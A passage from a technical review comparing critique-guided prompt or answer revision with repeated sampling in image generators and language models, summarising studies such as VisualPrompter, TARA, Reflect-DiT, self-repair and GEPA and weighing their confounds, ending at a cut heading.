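In *VisualPrompter*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the control in which the system tries again with the same prompt. VisualPrompter breaks a prompt into small facts, such as "there is a train" and "the train is above the plant", and a vision-language model checks each one against the first image. If any are missing, a language model adds detail to those facts, writes a new prompt from the full list and adds a few style keywords. The generator then makes a second image, which the user receives without a further check.

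The test used DSG-1k, a set of 1,060 prompts with 8,182 yes/no questions about what each image should contain. The score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and the scores here are for images from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Treatment of the prompt | Before any image | Only after a flawed first image |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 72.1 | 73.8 |
| Direct rewrite by a language model | 67.8 | 73.0 |
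| VisualPrompter's rewrite, fact by fact | 71.9 | 77.0 |

Redrawing the flawed images from the same prompt raised the score by 1.7 points, even without a gate. This kept the images that passed every check and replaced each flawed one with a new draw, which tends to be better than an image known to have errors. So about a third of VisualPrompter's 4.9-point gain comes from redrawing, and the other 3.2 points come from the revised prompt.

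The direct rewrite did worse than the plain redraw, even though it also followed a flawed image. Whether revising beats redrawing can therefore depend on how the system writes the new prompt. Wu and colleagues observed that the language model often added irrelevant details when it rewrote prompts directly, and that the generator had more trouble following the longer sentences.

The result is weaker because it covers only one generator and because models from the same family, Qwen2-VL, both found the missing facts and graded the final images. Using one family for both steps probably raises the scores of all three treatments in the right-hand column, since an image that passes the first check will tend to pass the final one. It is less clear that this favours revising over redrawing.

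#### Repairs chosen by type of error

In *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) object that VisualPrompter repairs every error by adding detail. Their system, TARA, sorts errors into eight types and words the repair differently for each. For a wrong count, it gives the number as both a word and a digit and asks for separate, fully visible objects. For a wrong position, it describes a simple layout that places both objects. For wrong lettering, it quotes the exact text and asks for large, legible letters.

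In TARA, a language model writes three drafts of the new prompt. One adds detail and is written without access to the error types, one uses the specific repairs, and one keeps the user's wording and appends the shortest phrases that might fix the problem. The model then merges the drafts into a single prompt. If the first image passes at least 72% of its checks, TARA adds the unchanged prompt to the drafts as a "re-seed" option, so that it can try another seed. TARA generates one new image and keeps it only if it scores higher than the first.

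Like VisualPrompter, TARA makes at most two images per prompt. Both averaged 1.64 images in these tests because about a third of the first images needed no repair. TARA made 3.4 language model calls per prompt, compared with 0.6 for VisualPrompter.

Across four generators, a single image from the original prompt averaged 68.3% on DSG-1k, compared with 70.8% for VisualPrompter and 76.4% for TARA. On TIFA, a similar benchmark, the averages were 76.2%, 82.8% and 85.4%, respectively. But the same model was used to find the errors, decide whether to keep the second image and grade the results, so TARA kept exactly the second images that the grader scored higher.

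Four other models then graded the same images. TARA still scored higher than VisualPrompter with every judge, but its lead fell from 5.6 points to between 2.7 and 4.1 on DSG-1k, and from 2.6 to about 2 on TIFA. A good part of the DSG-1k lead therefore depended on the original judge. VisualPrompter also has no gate, so TARA's remaining lead could come from better prompts or from having two images to choose between.

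#### Separating the repair from the gate

TARA's ablations help compare revision with sampling, although none of them tests redrawing the unchanged prompt and keeping the better image. On DSG-1k, the full system scored 82.8. Always returning the second image, without the gate to choose between the two, lowered the score by 3.6 points. Keeping the gate but removing the repairs specific to each error type lowered it by 3.8. This last version made the same number of images as the full system and chose between them in the same way, so only the wording of the new prompt can explain the difference.

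These figures need some caution because the full system scores 82.8 here but 76.4 in the main results, and the chart is labelled as covering 60 prompts from three sources, while the text describes 2,400 evaluations for each version.

The two papers together allow a rough estimate of how much revising prompts contributes to TARA's gain. TARA's average on DSG-1k is 8.1 points above that of a single image. Suppose that redrawing flawed images adds 1.7 points, as in VisualPrompter's test, and that a gate adds 3.6 points to redraws, as it does to TARA's repairs. Gated redraws would then account for 5.3 of the 8.1 points, leaving about three for the revised prompts. VisualPrompter's revisions beat a redraw by a similar margin, 3.2 points. The calculation mixes different judges and language models, so the missing test still needs to be run.

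VisualPrompter's advantage also looks fragile. When Liu and colleagues ran it to compare it with TARA, it raised Stable Diffusion 2.1's score on DSG-1k from 65.1 to 66.6, a gain no larger than Wu's team got from redrawing alone. The two groups used different language models to write the prompts and different judges to find the errors, and either could explain the weaker result.

Varying the threshold for the "re-seed" option gave weak evidence in favour of revising. As the threshold rose from 60% to 84%, fewer prompts qualified for a plain redraw, and TARA's gain over the first image grew from 8.2 to 9.9 points. The comparison used only 200 prompts and the gain didn't grow steadily, so this could be noise.

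Most repairs still failed. TARA kept the new image in 22.5% of cases for lettering errors, the lowest rate, and 29.7% for missing objects, the highest. A redraw would also sometimes beat a flawed first image, and without knowing how often, it is hard to tell how good these rates are.

People judged that TARA's images matched the request better than those from the original prompt, by 62% to 18% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 58% to 20% with FLUX.1-dev, with the rest ties. This suggests that the gate's decisions mostly agree with human judgment, but it doesn't show whether people would have liked a gated redraw just as much.

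### Revising after twenty samples

In *Reflection-Guided Dynamics Rectification for Text-to-Image Generation*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compare prompt revision directly with further sampling. For each task, they generated 20 images and kept the best. They then used ten more generator calls either for new samples or for ten successive prompt revisions, following Khan and colleagues' method with a fixed seed. Both methods returned the highest-scoring image, including the one they started from. For Qwen-Image-Edit, they used five initial edits and five more.

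The tasks covered people, general scenes, scientific diagrams and lettering. A judge scored each image from 0 to 100 on a checklist. "Errors fixed" is the share of a task's failed checklist items that were correct in the final image, averaged over tasks.

| Frozen model | Starting score | Gain, more samples | Gain, revision | Errors fixed, more samples | Errors fixed, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
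| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 56.9 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| SANA-1.5 | 46.6 | 1.54 | 3.41 | 3.4% | 9.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 70.3 | 1.27 | 2.99 | 7.9% | 10.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 72.8 | 2.07 | 3.41 | 14.0% | 20.3% |

Revision gained more than further sampling on three of the four models and about the same on the fourth. The test favours revision because it starts after 20 samples, which already capture most of the gains that sampling can easily provide. If scores follow a normal distribution, going from 20 to 30 samples raises the expected best score by only 0.18 standard deviations. Revision would be less likely to come out ahead in a test that started from a single image.

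Even with this advantage, ten revised prompts fixed only 6% to 10% of the errors on the three text-to-image models. The fixed seed may be one reason. In Xu and colleagues' examples, new seeds gave very different pictures, while revised prompts gave similar pictures that still lacked what the user had asked for.

A single model, Doubao Seed-2.1 Pro, wrote the feedback, chose the final images and graded them. Sampling used this judge only to choose images, whereas revision also used its feedback to write prompts, so quirks in its checklist scores could have helped revision more than sampling. Grading the same images with a second model would have tested this.

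#### Using the critique without rewriting the prompt

Xu and colleagues mainly propose using the critique inside the generator. They turn it into two short descriptions, one of the correct result (such as "two chimneys") and one of the current error ("three chimneys"). At each denoising step, the frozen generator predicts how the image should change under each description. The method adds the difference between the two predictions to the normal update, which pushes the image away from the error and towards the correction. It makes ten images with different strengths of this adjustment and keeps the best.

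This method gained an average of 4.2 points across the four models, compared with 2.8 for revised prompts and 1.6 for more samples. The generator can therefore avoid at least some of the errors that remain after prompt revision. The method needs access to the denoising process, so users of a closed commercial model can't apply it.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critique matters. The method gained only 1.2 points with descriptions based on mismatched feedback and 1.3 with a random direction, close to the 1.6 from ordinary sampling. So new candidates add a point or more however they are produced, and only the gain beyond that can come from the critique. The paper reports no equivalent test for prompt revision, which would involve rewriting each prompt using another image's critique.

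If the same is true of revised prompts, perhaps 1.2 to 1.6 points of their average 2.8-point gain come from selection alone. Systems that combine several methods are even harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues describe RAISE as coordinating prompt rewriting, new seeds and image editing, and a single score for that combination couldn't separate their effects.

### Generators that see their earlier attempts

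Reflect-DiT is a version of the generator SANA-1.0 that takes earlier images and critiques as inputs alongside the user's unchanged prompt. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2025) trained it in about a day on 78,500 pairs of images and feedback.

On GenEval with 20 images per prompt, the original generator, SANA, scored 0.751 with best-of-20 and Reflect-DiT scored 0.807. Some of that difference could come from Reflect-DiT's extra training, so Li and colleagues also applied best-of-20 to a version of SANA with ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 0.767. Reflect-DiT scored 0.776 with only four images. Its largest gain over best-of-20 from the original generator was on positions, where it scored 0.66 instead of 0.54. It also gained 0.09 on prompts with two objects.

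Reflect-DiT's score depended heavily on how many earlier images and critiques the generator received as input. After 20 images, it scored 0.766 with one earlier image and its critique, 0.781 with two and 0.807 with three. The score with one was no better than that of ordinary fine-tuning with best-of-20. A single critique may therefore help little, even when the generator is trained to use it, which fits the weak results for two rounds in the study by Jaiswal and colleagues.

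The judge and the generator were both trained on GenEval-style prompts and on the kind of object-detector feedback that GenEval uses for grading, so a test on more varied prompts is useful. On 100 such prompts, people preferred Reflect-DiT's image 53.3% of the time and the best-of-20 image 32.3% of the time.

A language model that draws by writing code can take its earlier attempts as input without any special architecture. In *IntroSVG* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a picture as SVG, a text format for vector graphics, and a program turns the code into an image. The same model criticises the image and then revises the code using the draft and the critique, so the draft carries over to the next attempt, as it does in editing.

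Three rounds of revision lowered IntroSVG's Fréchet Inception Distance from 29.8 to 26.2. This measure compares a set of generated images with real ones, and lower is better. Scores for aesthetics and match with the prompt rose slightly. These figures compare one draft with four successive ones, so they don't show whether choosing among four independent drafts would have helped as much.

General-purpose models improved in the same loop without special training. Grok-4 went from 41.4 to 32.9, GPT-5 from 35.9 to 32.7 and GPT-4o from 37.8 to 36.3. However, in their main results comparing IntroSVG with its competitors, Wang and colleagues list Grok-4 at 33.1 without any loop. Measured from that score, Grok-4 improved by only 0.2, which shows how much the starting point can vary between runs or set-ups.

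### The comparisons side by side

The baselines in this table differ in strength. VisualPrompter is a weak baseline for TARA because it lacks a gate. IntroSVG is compared with its own first draft, which uses a quarter of the loop's generator calls.

| Study | What is revised | Budget | Baseline | Result, loop against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaiswal and colleagues, ConceptMix with seven concepts | Mostly the image, sometimes the prompt | 16 calls | Best-of-16 | 66.5% against 49.6% solved, Qwen-Image |
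| Jaiswal and colleagues, Visual Jenga | Editing instruction | Up to 4 edits per step | Best-of-4 | 43 against 36 of 56 scenes |
| Wu and colleagues, VisualPrompter | Prompt | Up to 2 images | Redraw after a flawed image | 77.0 against 73.8 on DSG-1k |
| Liu and colleagues, TARA | Prompt, with a gate | Up to 2 images | VisualPrompter, no gate | 76.4 against 70.8 on DSG-1k; lead of 2.7 to 4.1 with other judges |
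| Xu and colleagues, method of Khan and colleagues | Prompt | 10 more images after best-of-20, or 5 after best-of-5 for editing | The same number of new samples | Average gain of 2.8 against 1.6 points |
| Li and colleagues, Reflect-DiT | Inputs to a specially trained generator | 20 images | Fine-tuning and best-of-20 | 0.807 against 0.767 on GenEval |
| Wang and colleagues, IntroSVG | Drawing code | 1 draft and 3 revisions | First draft | Fréchet distance of 26.2 against 29.8 |

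## Revision and sampling compared in language models

Unlike most image generators, a language model can take its earlier attempt and a critique as input without special training, because the request x, the first answer y₁ and the critique f₁ are all text. The model reads them together and writes a second answer:

y₂ ∼ π(y | x, y₁, f₁)

Most work on language models revises the answer directly and leaves the prompt unchanged. Strictly speaking, this isn't a generate-critique-refine loop, because the critique isn't used to revise the prompt. The draft's strengths and mistakes can both carry over into the revised answer, as in image editing.

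Compute use also differs from the image case, because a language model often writes its own critiques. A critique can be as long as the answer, so counting only answers understates the compute that revision uses. One remedy is to count output tokens, the pieces of words that the model writes, as *SETS* (2025) does for a method in which a model checks and corrects itself. If answers are short, such as a number, a system that samples can also choose by majority vote, without a judge, which isn't possible with images.

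### Early comparisons

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise summaries and rewrite them. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten summary mentioned Minecraft.

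A model could rewrite its summary with a critique, rewrite it without one, or write eight new summaries and keep the one it rated least likely to contain a flaw. If it rated the original summary higher than a rewrite, it kept the original. Small models gained almost nothing from rewriting. For large models, a critique seemed to help only if the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Rewriting with that critique did about as well as choosing from eight new summaries, at roughly equal compute.

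However, writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the best may have worked better still. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from revising and selecting, and little from the critique. The results were noisy, and Saunders and colleagues say only that critiques "may not be competitive if controlling for compute".

#### Repairing programs

In programming, both methods can use tests as a reliable judge. For *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had a model write several programs for each problem. If none passed the tests, the model received the error messages, explained what was wrong and wrote repairs. They compared this with having the model write the same total number of programs from scratch.

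On 300 problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges, the best use of the budget was to write many first drafts. When GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and one repair of each, its success rate was 1.05 times that of writing 20 drafts without repairs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, its success rate was only 0.97 times that of writing 22 drafts. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. They found the same overall trends when they measured the budget in tokens, which includes the explanations written during revision.

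They found it hard to predict when repair would beat sampling new programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but so did fresh programs. The p′ and p in the break-even condition therefore tend to rise together, and a high repair success rate doesn't show that repairing was the better choice.

Better explanations made a clearer difference. GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4's explanations than with its own, and with GPT-4's it beat fresh sampling at every budget. In a smaller test, 16 people explained what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% with its own. On competition problems, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human explanations.

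#### Correcting answers without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied revision without tests in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. Some earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without this stopping rule, after up to two rounds of correction.

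| Model and test | First answer | Corrected, no outside help | Corrected, stopping once right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without outside help, correction made every result worse. GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three quarters of the mathematics questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake.

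Even the gains in the last column are weak evidence that critiques help, because the common-sense questions have only five options each. Once the first choice is known to be wrong, trying two of the other four at random would fix half of the errors on average. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, most of the way to 89.7%.

Huang and colleagues also tested a debate in which three copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses, the debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. A vote over only three answers scored 82.5%.

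The models date from 2023, but the lesson for designing experiments still applies. A correct stopping signal is valuable by itself, so experiments comparing revision with sampling should give it to both.

### Small errors and wrong approaches

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether the best mix of revising and sampling depends on problem difficulty, using a PaLM 2 model on the MATH competition problems. Ordinary prompting hardly helped existing models correct their reasoning, so the researchers trained the model to revise. Each training example consisted of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one, preferably a similar one. The examples contained no written critiques, so the model had to identify the errors in the earlier answers itself.

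With the same number of answers, revising in sequence did slightly better than sampling in parallel. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 answers to each question and used the success rates to sort the questions into five difficulty groups. With a budget of 128 answers, one long chain of revisions worked best on the easier questions, while several chains, each starting from a new attempt, worked best on the harder ones. Choosing the mix of revision and parallel sampling by difficulty could beat best-of-256 with 64 answers, not counting the compute used to estimate difficulty. On the hardest questions, extra compute of any kind helped very little.

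Their explanation is that a first answer to an easy question is often on the right track and needs only a local correction, such as fixing an arithmetic error. A hard question may need a different approach, which a model may never find if it keeps revising a bad one.

The earlier calculation, in which each further failure strengthened the case for revising, rested on the assumption that a revision works equally well on easy and hard prompts. But if the revision inherits a wrong approach, p′ can be as low as p, and more sampling at least provides variety. The loop of Jaiswal and colleagues, which mostly edits images, likewise removed a smaller share of Qwen-Image's failures on the most complicated prompts.

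A revised prompt starts a new image, so it doesn't keep a bad layout. Bhatnagar found that the layout forms in the early denoising steps, so a wrong position is more like a wrong approach than a slip. Prompt revision may therefore suit such errors better than editing does. Editing may be better for a misspelt word in an otherwise good picture.

Revising can also turn correct answers into wrong ones, which happened to about 38% of the correct answers from Snell and colleagues' model at the next step. To handle this, they chose the final answer from the whole chain of revisions, using either a vote or a verifier, a model trained to judge correctness. A revision method thus needs a way to check answers, just as best-of-n does, unless every revision is sure to be an improvement.

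### What the critic knows

A revision can fail because the model doesn't notice what is wrong or because it can't fix it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes by controlling how much the model is told about its mistakes. It tests 34 models on 1,000 problems from fields such as mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 finds that it satisfies all of them. A model can revise its first answer up to four times.

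The table shows the percentage of problems passed. In the third column the model had to find its own mistakes, and in the last column it was told which checklist items it had failed. Two models were also tested in a version where they saw the whole checklist before revising but weren't told which items they had failed.

| Model | First answer | No feedback | Whole checklist | Failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
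| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | | 30.1 |

Most models could fix their answers once they knew what to fix. Two models saw the whole checklist, which gave each of them about 70% of the advantage that feedback on failed items had over no feedback. Much of the apparent benefit of a critique therefore came from a fuller description of the task. When models received only half of the checklist items as feedback, they addressed those but still struggled with the others.

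A critic in ordinary use would rarely have this much information. The checklist is also the grading scheme, and for most problems Lee and colleagues derived it from a reference answer, so some items may reveal part of the solution. They also didn't compare revision with best-of-n, so the results show that good feedback can fix a poor answer, but not how many new samples it would take to get the same improvement.

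Newer evidence suggests that outside feedback still helps, though not always this much. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without feedback. On realistic data, a large model resolved the issues in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. On artificial flaws, the large model's rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

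The small model gained more here, whereas in RefineBench the smallest models gained less than most. This may be because a revision in the newer study only had to resolve the issues in question, while in RefineBench it had to satisfy the whole checklist. A small model may fix one problem that someone points out and still fail a task with ten requirements.

#### Detailed feedback against "wrong"

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, come closer to isolating the effect of a critique's content. A model had up to ten chances to correct a wrong answer, and the loop stopped when it got the answer right. In one version, the model was told only that its answer was wrong. In another, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake using the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. A filter removed the final answer from these explanations.

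Both versions had the same number of attempts and the same perfect stopping signal, so the difference in results comes from what the feedback contained. With detailed explanations, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, 26.7 points more than with the bare verdict. The set has only 30 problems, so the difference is eight problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

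This still isn't a comparison with independent sampling, because the model could see all its earlier answers and Jiang and colleagues ran it without randomness. A model told only that its answer was wrong may stay close to that answer, whereas a fresh sample is drawn without seeing it. On multiple-choice tests, models often kept choosing the same one or two options, even after the feedback had ruled them out.

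#### Good feedback that doesn't help

Models still failed some problems after receiving detailed feedback. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy each model would reach if it fully used all the good feedback it received. On AIME, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below that estimate. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

Another model, o4-mini, then classified the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, had failed to solve after ten rounds. Depending on the task, between 63% and 100% of these failures happened despite clear and accurate feedback. Faulty feedback accounted for most of the rest. Human annotators checked a sample of the classifications and agreed with 96% of them.

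It isn't clear why this happens. The failures were not clearly related to the model's confidence in its first answer, the length of the reasoning required or how well known the subject was. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

Adding randomness with each round made little difference by itself. Drawing 25 answers per round instead of one, and discarding those that had already proved wrong, helped somewhat, but the models still fell short of the target. The improvement suggests that the models fail partly because they repeat old answers, which sampling can address but a better critique may not.

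### Turning a reward model's scores into advice

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, found a way to get written feedback from a reward model that returns only scores. Their method, TPO, works as follows:

1. The language model writes five answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The language model compares the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and explains why the first is better.
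3. It turns this explanation into instructions for improvement.
4. It writes five new answers from the instructions, and the reward model scores those as well.
5. The method repeats steps 2 to 4 with the best and worst answers found so far, then returns the best answer from any round.

With two rounds of revision, TPO writes 19 texts, of which 15 are answers and four are critiques or revision instructions. GPT-4 preferred its results to those of best-of-30 in 65.2% of comparisons and to those of best-of-60 in 57.5%. Revision prompts are longer than the original request, but this is unlikely to cancel the advantage of generating 19 texts instead of 60.

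Length is a more serious concern, because judges often prefer longer answers. In one of the examples, the model is told to add more examples and mention limitations. On AlpacaEval 2, which reports win rates with and without a correction for length, TPO raised the uncorrected rate of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct from 34.9% to 48.5%, but the corrected rate only from 36.9% to 39.1%. Li and colleagues don't mention a length correction in the comparison with best-of-n, so part of TPO's lead there could come from longer answers.

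Seeing both a good and a bad answer seems to help the model revise. A simpler version, in which the model revised its best answer without seeing a bad one, improved less from the second round on, though the first round brought the largest gain in both versions. This simpler version added little for models that had already gone through preference training. The scores give the language model information about the judge's preferences that it might not infer from one answer.

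The generator also has to be good enough to use the advice. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the generator, the reward model's scores fell from round to round. Saunders and colleagues found a similar limit with their small models three years earlier.

As with images, retraining the model can take less compute than running TPO on every request if there are enough requests. Li and colleagues estimate that training the 70B model on preferences takes 72,840 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations) and that TPO takes about 9.3 per request. The training therefore takes as much compute as about 7,800 uses of TPO.

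### Revising the prompt for a language model

Some of these results should carry over to loops that revise only the prompt. A critic with information the generator lacks should help in both cases, since that information can go into a new prompt as easily as into a comment on a draft. For example, a judge can detect from an image that the train is on the ground, which was information unavailable to the generator when it started. This may be why critiques of images can help even when a language model's review of its own reasoning doesn't.

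The rates at which models keep, copy or spoil earlier answers don't apply when a generator starts over from a revised prompt, because it isn't given its earlier draft and can't get stuck on it in the same way.

Huang and colleagues also examined a task from an earlier study of self-correction, in which a model has to write sentences that use 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly say that the text must include all of them, and the model learned this only from the feedback. Self-correction raised the share of concepts covered from 44.0% to 67.0% in one test and from 53.0% to 61.1% in another. When Huang and colleagues changed the first prompt to ask for all the concepts, a single answer covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

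Adding the sentence amounts to blind rewriting, and it did better with one call than the loop did with seven. An experiment on prompt revision therefore needs a good first prompt as well as a sampling baseline. But blind rewrites didn't help in VisualPrompter's tests on images.

#### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) revises the prompt without changing the model's weights. It searches for one prompt that works for a whole task, whereas the loops for images write a new prompt for each failed output.

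In each round, GEPA runs the current prompt on a few training examples. A language model reads the prompt, the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and proposes a new prompt. GEPA then runs the new prompt on the same examples and keeps it only if the score improves, a form of accept-or-revert gate. Each revision draws on several examples, so it depends less on one unlucky output.

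GEPA keeps track of which prompts do best on each validation example, discards any prompt that another matches or beats on every example, and picks the next prompt to revise from the rest. Prompts that lead on more examples are more likely to be picked. A prompt that has solved an unusual case can therefore contribute to later versions even if its average isn't the best. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

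One task was to write a second search query for a question that needs information from several documents. The starting prompt only named the inputs and the output. The final prompt was a page long and contained lessons from earlier failures. For example, if the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

On six tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average and up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 runs of the system, and GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a written account of a failure contains far more information than a score. GEPA also improved results by more than twice as much as MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, so searching for a better prompt doesn't explain the whole gain.

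Huang and colleagues' objection may still apply because the starting prompt was minimal, and a person who knew the task might have written some of these lessons into it. GEPA's comparison with reinforcement learning also doesn't show whether revision beats best-of-n on a single request. GEPA uses compute differently from either of those methods, because it generates its critiques once and can then use the finished prompt on every new request without another revision.

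## Whether better prompts release ability the generator already has

Revising the prompt doesn't change a frozen generator's weights, so if the revised prompt succeeds, the generator was in one sense already able to make the image. The latent capability hypothesis has to mean more than this, because a prompt can also supply part of the solution that the generator would otherwise have to produce.

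### Ability, prompts and luck

Let q be the user's request, which also serves as the first prompt. The success rate of any prompt c is the share of seeds for which the generator's image satisfies the request:

p(q, c) = P_s[G_θ(c, s) satisfies q]

The highest success rate that any allowed prompt can reach is

p*(q) = max_{c ∈ C} p(q, c),

where C is the set of allowed prompts. An ability is under-elicited if p(q, q) is low and p*(q) is high. It is absent if p*(q) is low too. If p(q, q) is high and the image is still wrong, the user had bad luck with the seed.

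Suppose the prompt "a photo of a train above a potted plant" works for 5% of seeds. If a prompt that puts the train on a bridge works for 85%, the original prompt under-elicited an ability the generator already had. If no prompt does better than 5%, the ability is absent. Real cases will often fall in between, so the gap between p(q, q), the original prompt's success rate, and p*(q), the best rate any prompt achieves, is more useful than labeling the ability "under-elicited" or "absent".

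Drawing more samples can show whether a failure was bad luck, but not whether the model lacks the ability or the prompt failed to elicit it. On each of ten of Bhatnagar's prompts, the original model failed all 1,024 attempts, so its success rate on each is probably below 0.3%. Bad luck alone doesn't explain these failures, but a different wording might still work. If one did, it would prove that the model has the ability, but failed wordings can't strictly prove that the ability is absent, however many are tried.

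### The hypothesis step by step

As an explanation of why a critique loop works, the latent capability hypothesis combines four claims:

1. For many failed requests, there is a prompt with which the frozen generator would usually succeed.
2. The user's prompt is not one of these.
3. A judge that has seen the failed image can find such a prompt.
4. The loop's images improve for this reason, and not because of extra draws or a grader that shares the judge's tastes.

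If revised prompts succeed more often, then better prompts than the originals exist. It is harder to tell whether the improvement reflects the generator's ability or the judge's.

Suppose a user asks for "a blackboard showing the answer to 17 × 23" and the generator writes 417. The critic works out the product and revises the prompt to "a blackboard with the number 391 written in chalk", which the generator gets right every time. If C includes every possible text, then by the definition above the generator had an under-elicited ability to satisfy the original request. But this doesn't show that it can multiply, because the critic did the arithmetic and the generator only had to write the number. In the extreme case, a critic could dictate the colour of every small patch of the picture, and the generator would do little more than fill them in.

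The definition therefore needs a limit on C. A reasonable limit would allow prompts that reword the request or point to something in the generator's other inputs, but not prompts that contain an answer someone had to work out or look up. This would exclude "391" but allow "keep the awning green" in the café example, because the green awning is in the source photograph. The bridge under the train is a borderline case because it adds no fact the user needed but solves a small design problem for the generator.

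### Prompt revision against fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues proposed the hypothesis to explain their results in image editing, where a single revision often did as well as reinforcement learning. They tested two editing models, Flux.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, on three benchmarks. ImgEdit-Bench scores edits out of 5 and GEdit-Bench out of 10. PICA-Bench scores edits out of 100 on whether they get physical effects such as reflections and shadows right. They used the blind rewriter, PromptEnhancer, only on PICA-Bench.

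| Editor | Method | ImgEdit-Bench | GEdit-Bench | PICA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 Kontext | Unchanged | 3.52 | 6.51 | 41.07 |
| Flux.1 Kontext | Blind rewriting | | | 45.28 |
| Flux.1 Kontext | Reinforcement learning | 3.84 | 7.37 | 44.25 |
| Flux.1 Kontext | Prompt revision | 4.01 | 7.23 | 48.12 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Unchanged | 4.27 | 7.56 | 49.71 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Blind rewriting | | | 50.97 |
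| Qwen-Image-Edit | Reinforcement learning | 4.38 | 8.29 | 54.11 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Prompt revision | 4.43 | 8.33 | 55.65 |

Prompt revision beat reinforcement learning in five of the six comparisons, though two of the leads were tiny. The exception was Flux on GEdit-Bench, which grades instruction following and visual quality separately. Both methods improved instruction following by almost the same amount, from 7.16 to 7.77 with revision and 7.75 with reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning raised visual quality from 7.37 to 8.24, while revision raised it only to 7.61. This makes sense if a prompt can change what the generator draws more easily than how well it draws.

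The comparison depends on how good the fine-tuning was. Wang and colleagues point out that they trained only a small set of added weights, which limits how much the model can change, and that their training requests may not cover what the benchmarks test. Revision beat this fine-tuning, but a longer or broader training run might do better.

The gains were also uneven. On ImgEdit-Bench, revision raised Flux's score for extracting an object from 2.15 to 3.37 and for removing one from 2.94 to 3.84, compared with 2.68 and 2.92 for reinforcement learning. But revision lowered the score for composite edits from 2.96 to 2.70. On PICA-Bench, it lowered the scores for refraction, the bending of light through glass or water, from 43.86 to 40.35 with Flux and from 57.46 to 55.70 with Qwen-Image-Edit. Reinforcement learning with the same judge also lowered both refraction scores. The editors may lack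 the ability, or the judge may not notice the errors. Wang and colleagues say that their judge misses the same things as its teacher, possibly including fine points of physics.

Blind rewriting accounts for a good part of the effect on Flux. It raised the PICA-Bench score by 4.2 points without anyone looking at an image, compared with 7.1 for revision. More than half of revision's lead comes from the category of changes that affect the whole scene, where revision scored 55.30 and blind rewriting scored 44.15. Blind rewriting scored higher on refraction, cause and effect, and local changes. With Qwen-Image-Edit, blind rewriting gained only 1.3 points, compared with 5.9 for revision.

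The overall PICA-Bench scores also seem to be averaged in different ways. For Flux, a plain average of the eight categories matches the reported 48.12 for revision and 44.25 for reinforcement learning. The same calculation gives 41.95 for the unchanged editor and 45.58 for blind rewriting, which differ from the reported scores. With plain averages throughout, revision beats the unchanged editor by 6.2 points and blind rewriting by 2.5.

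Wang and colleagues did not test redrawing with the unchanged prompt, so some of that lead could come from the second draw. They also compared two different rewriting models, so a better test of the critique would have RationalRewards itself rewrite each request without an image as input.

#### Two inconsistencies

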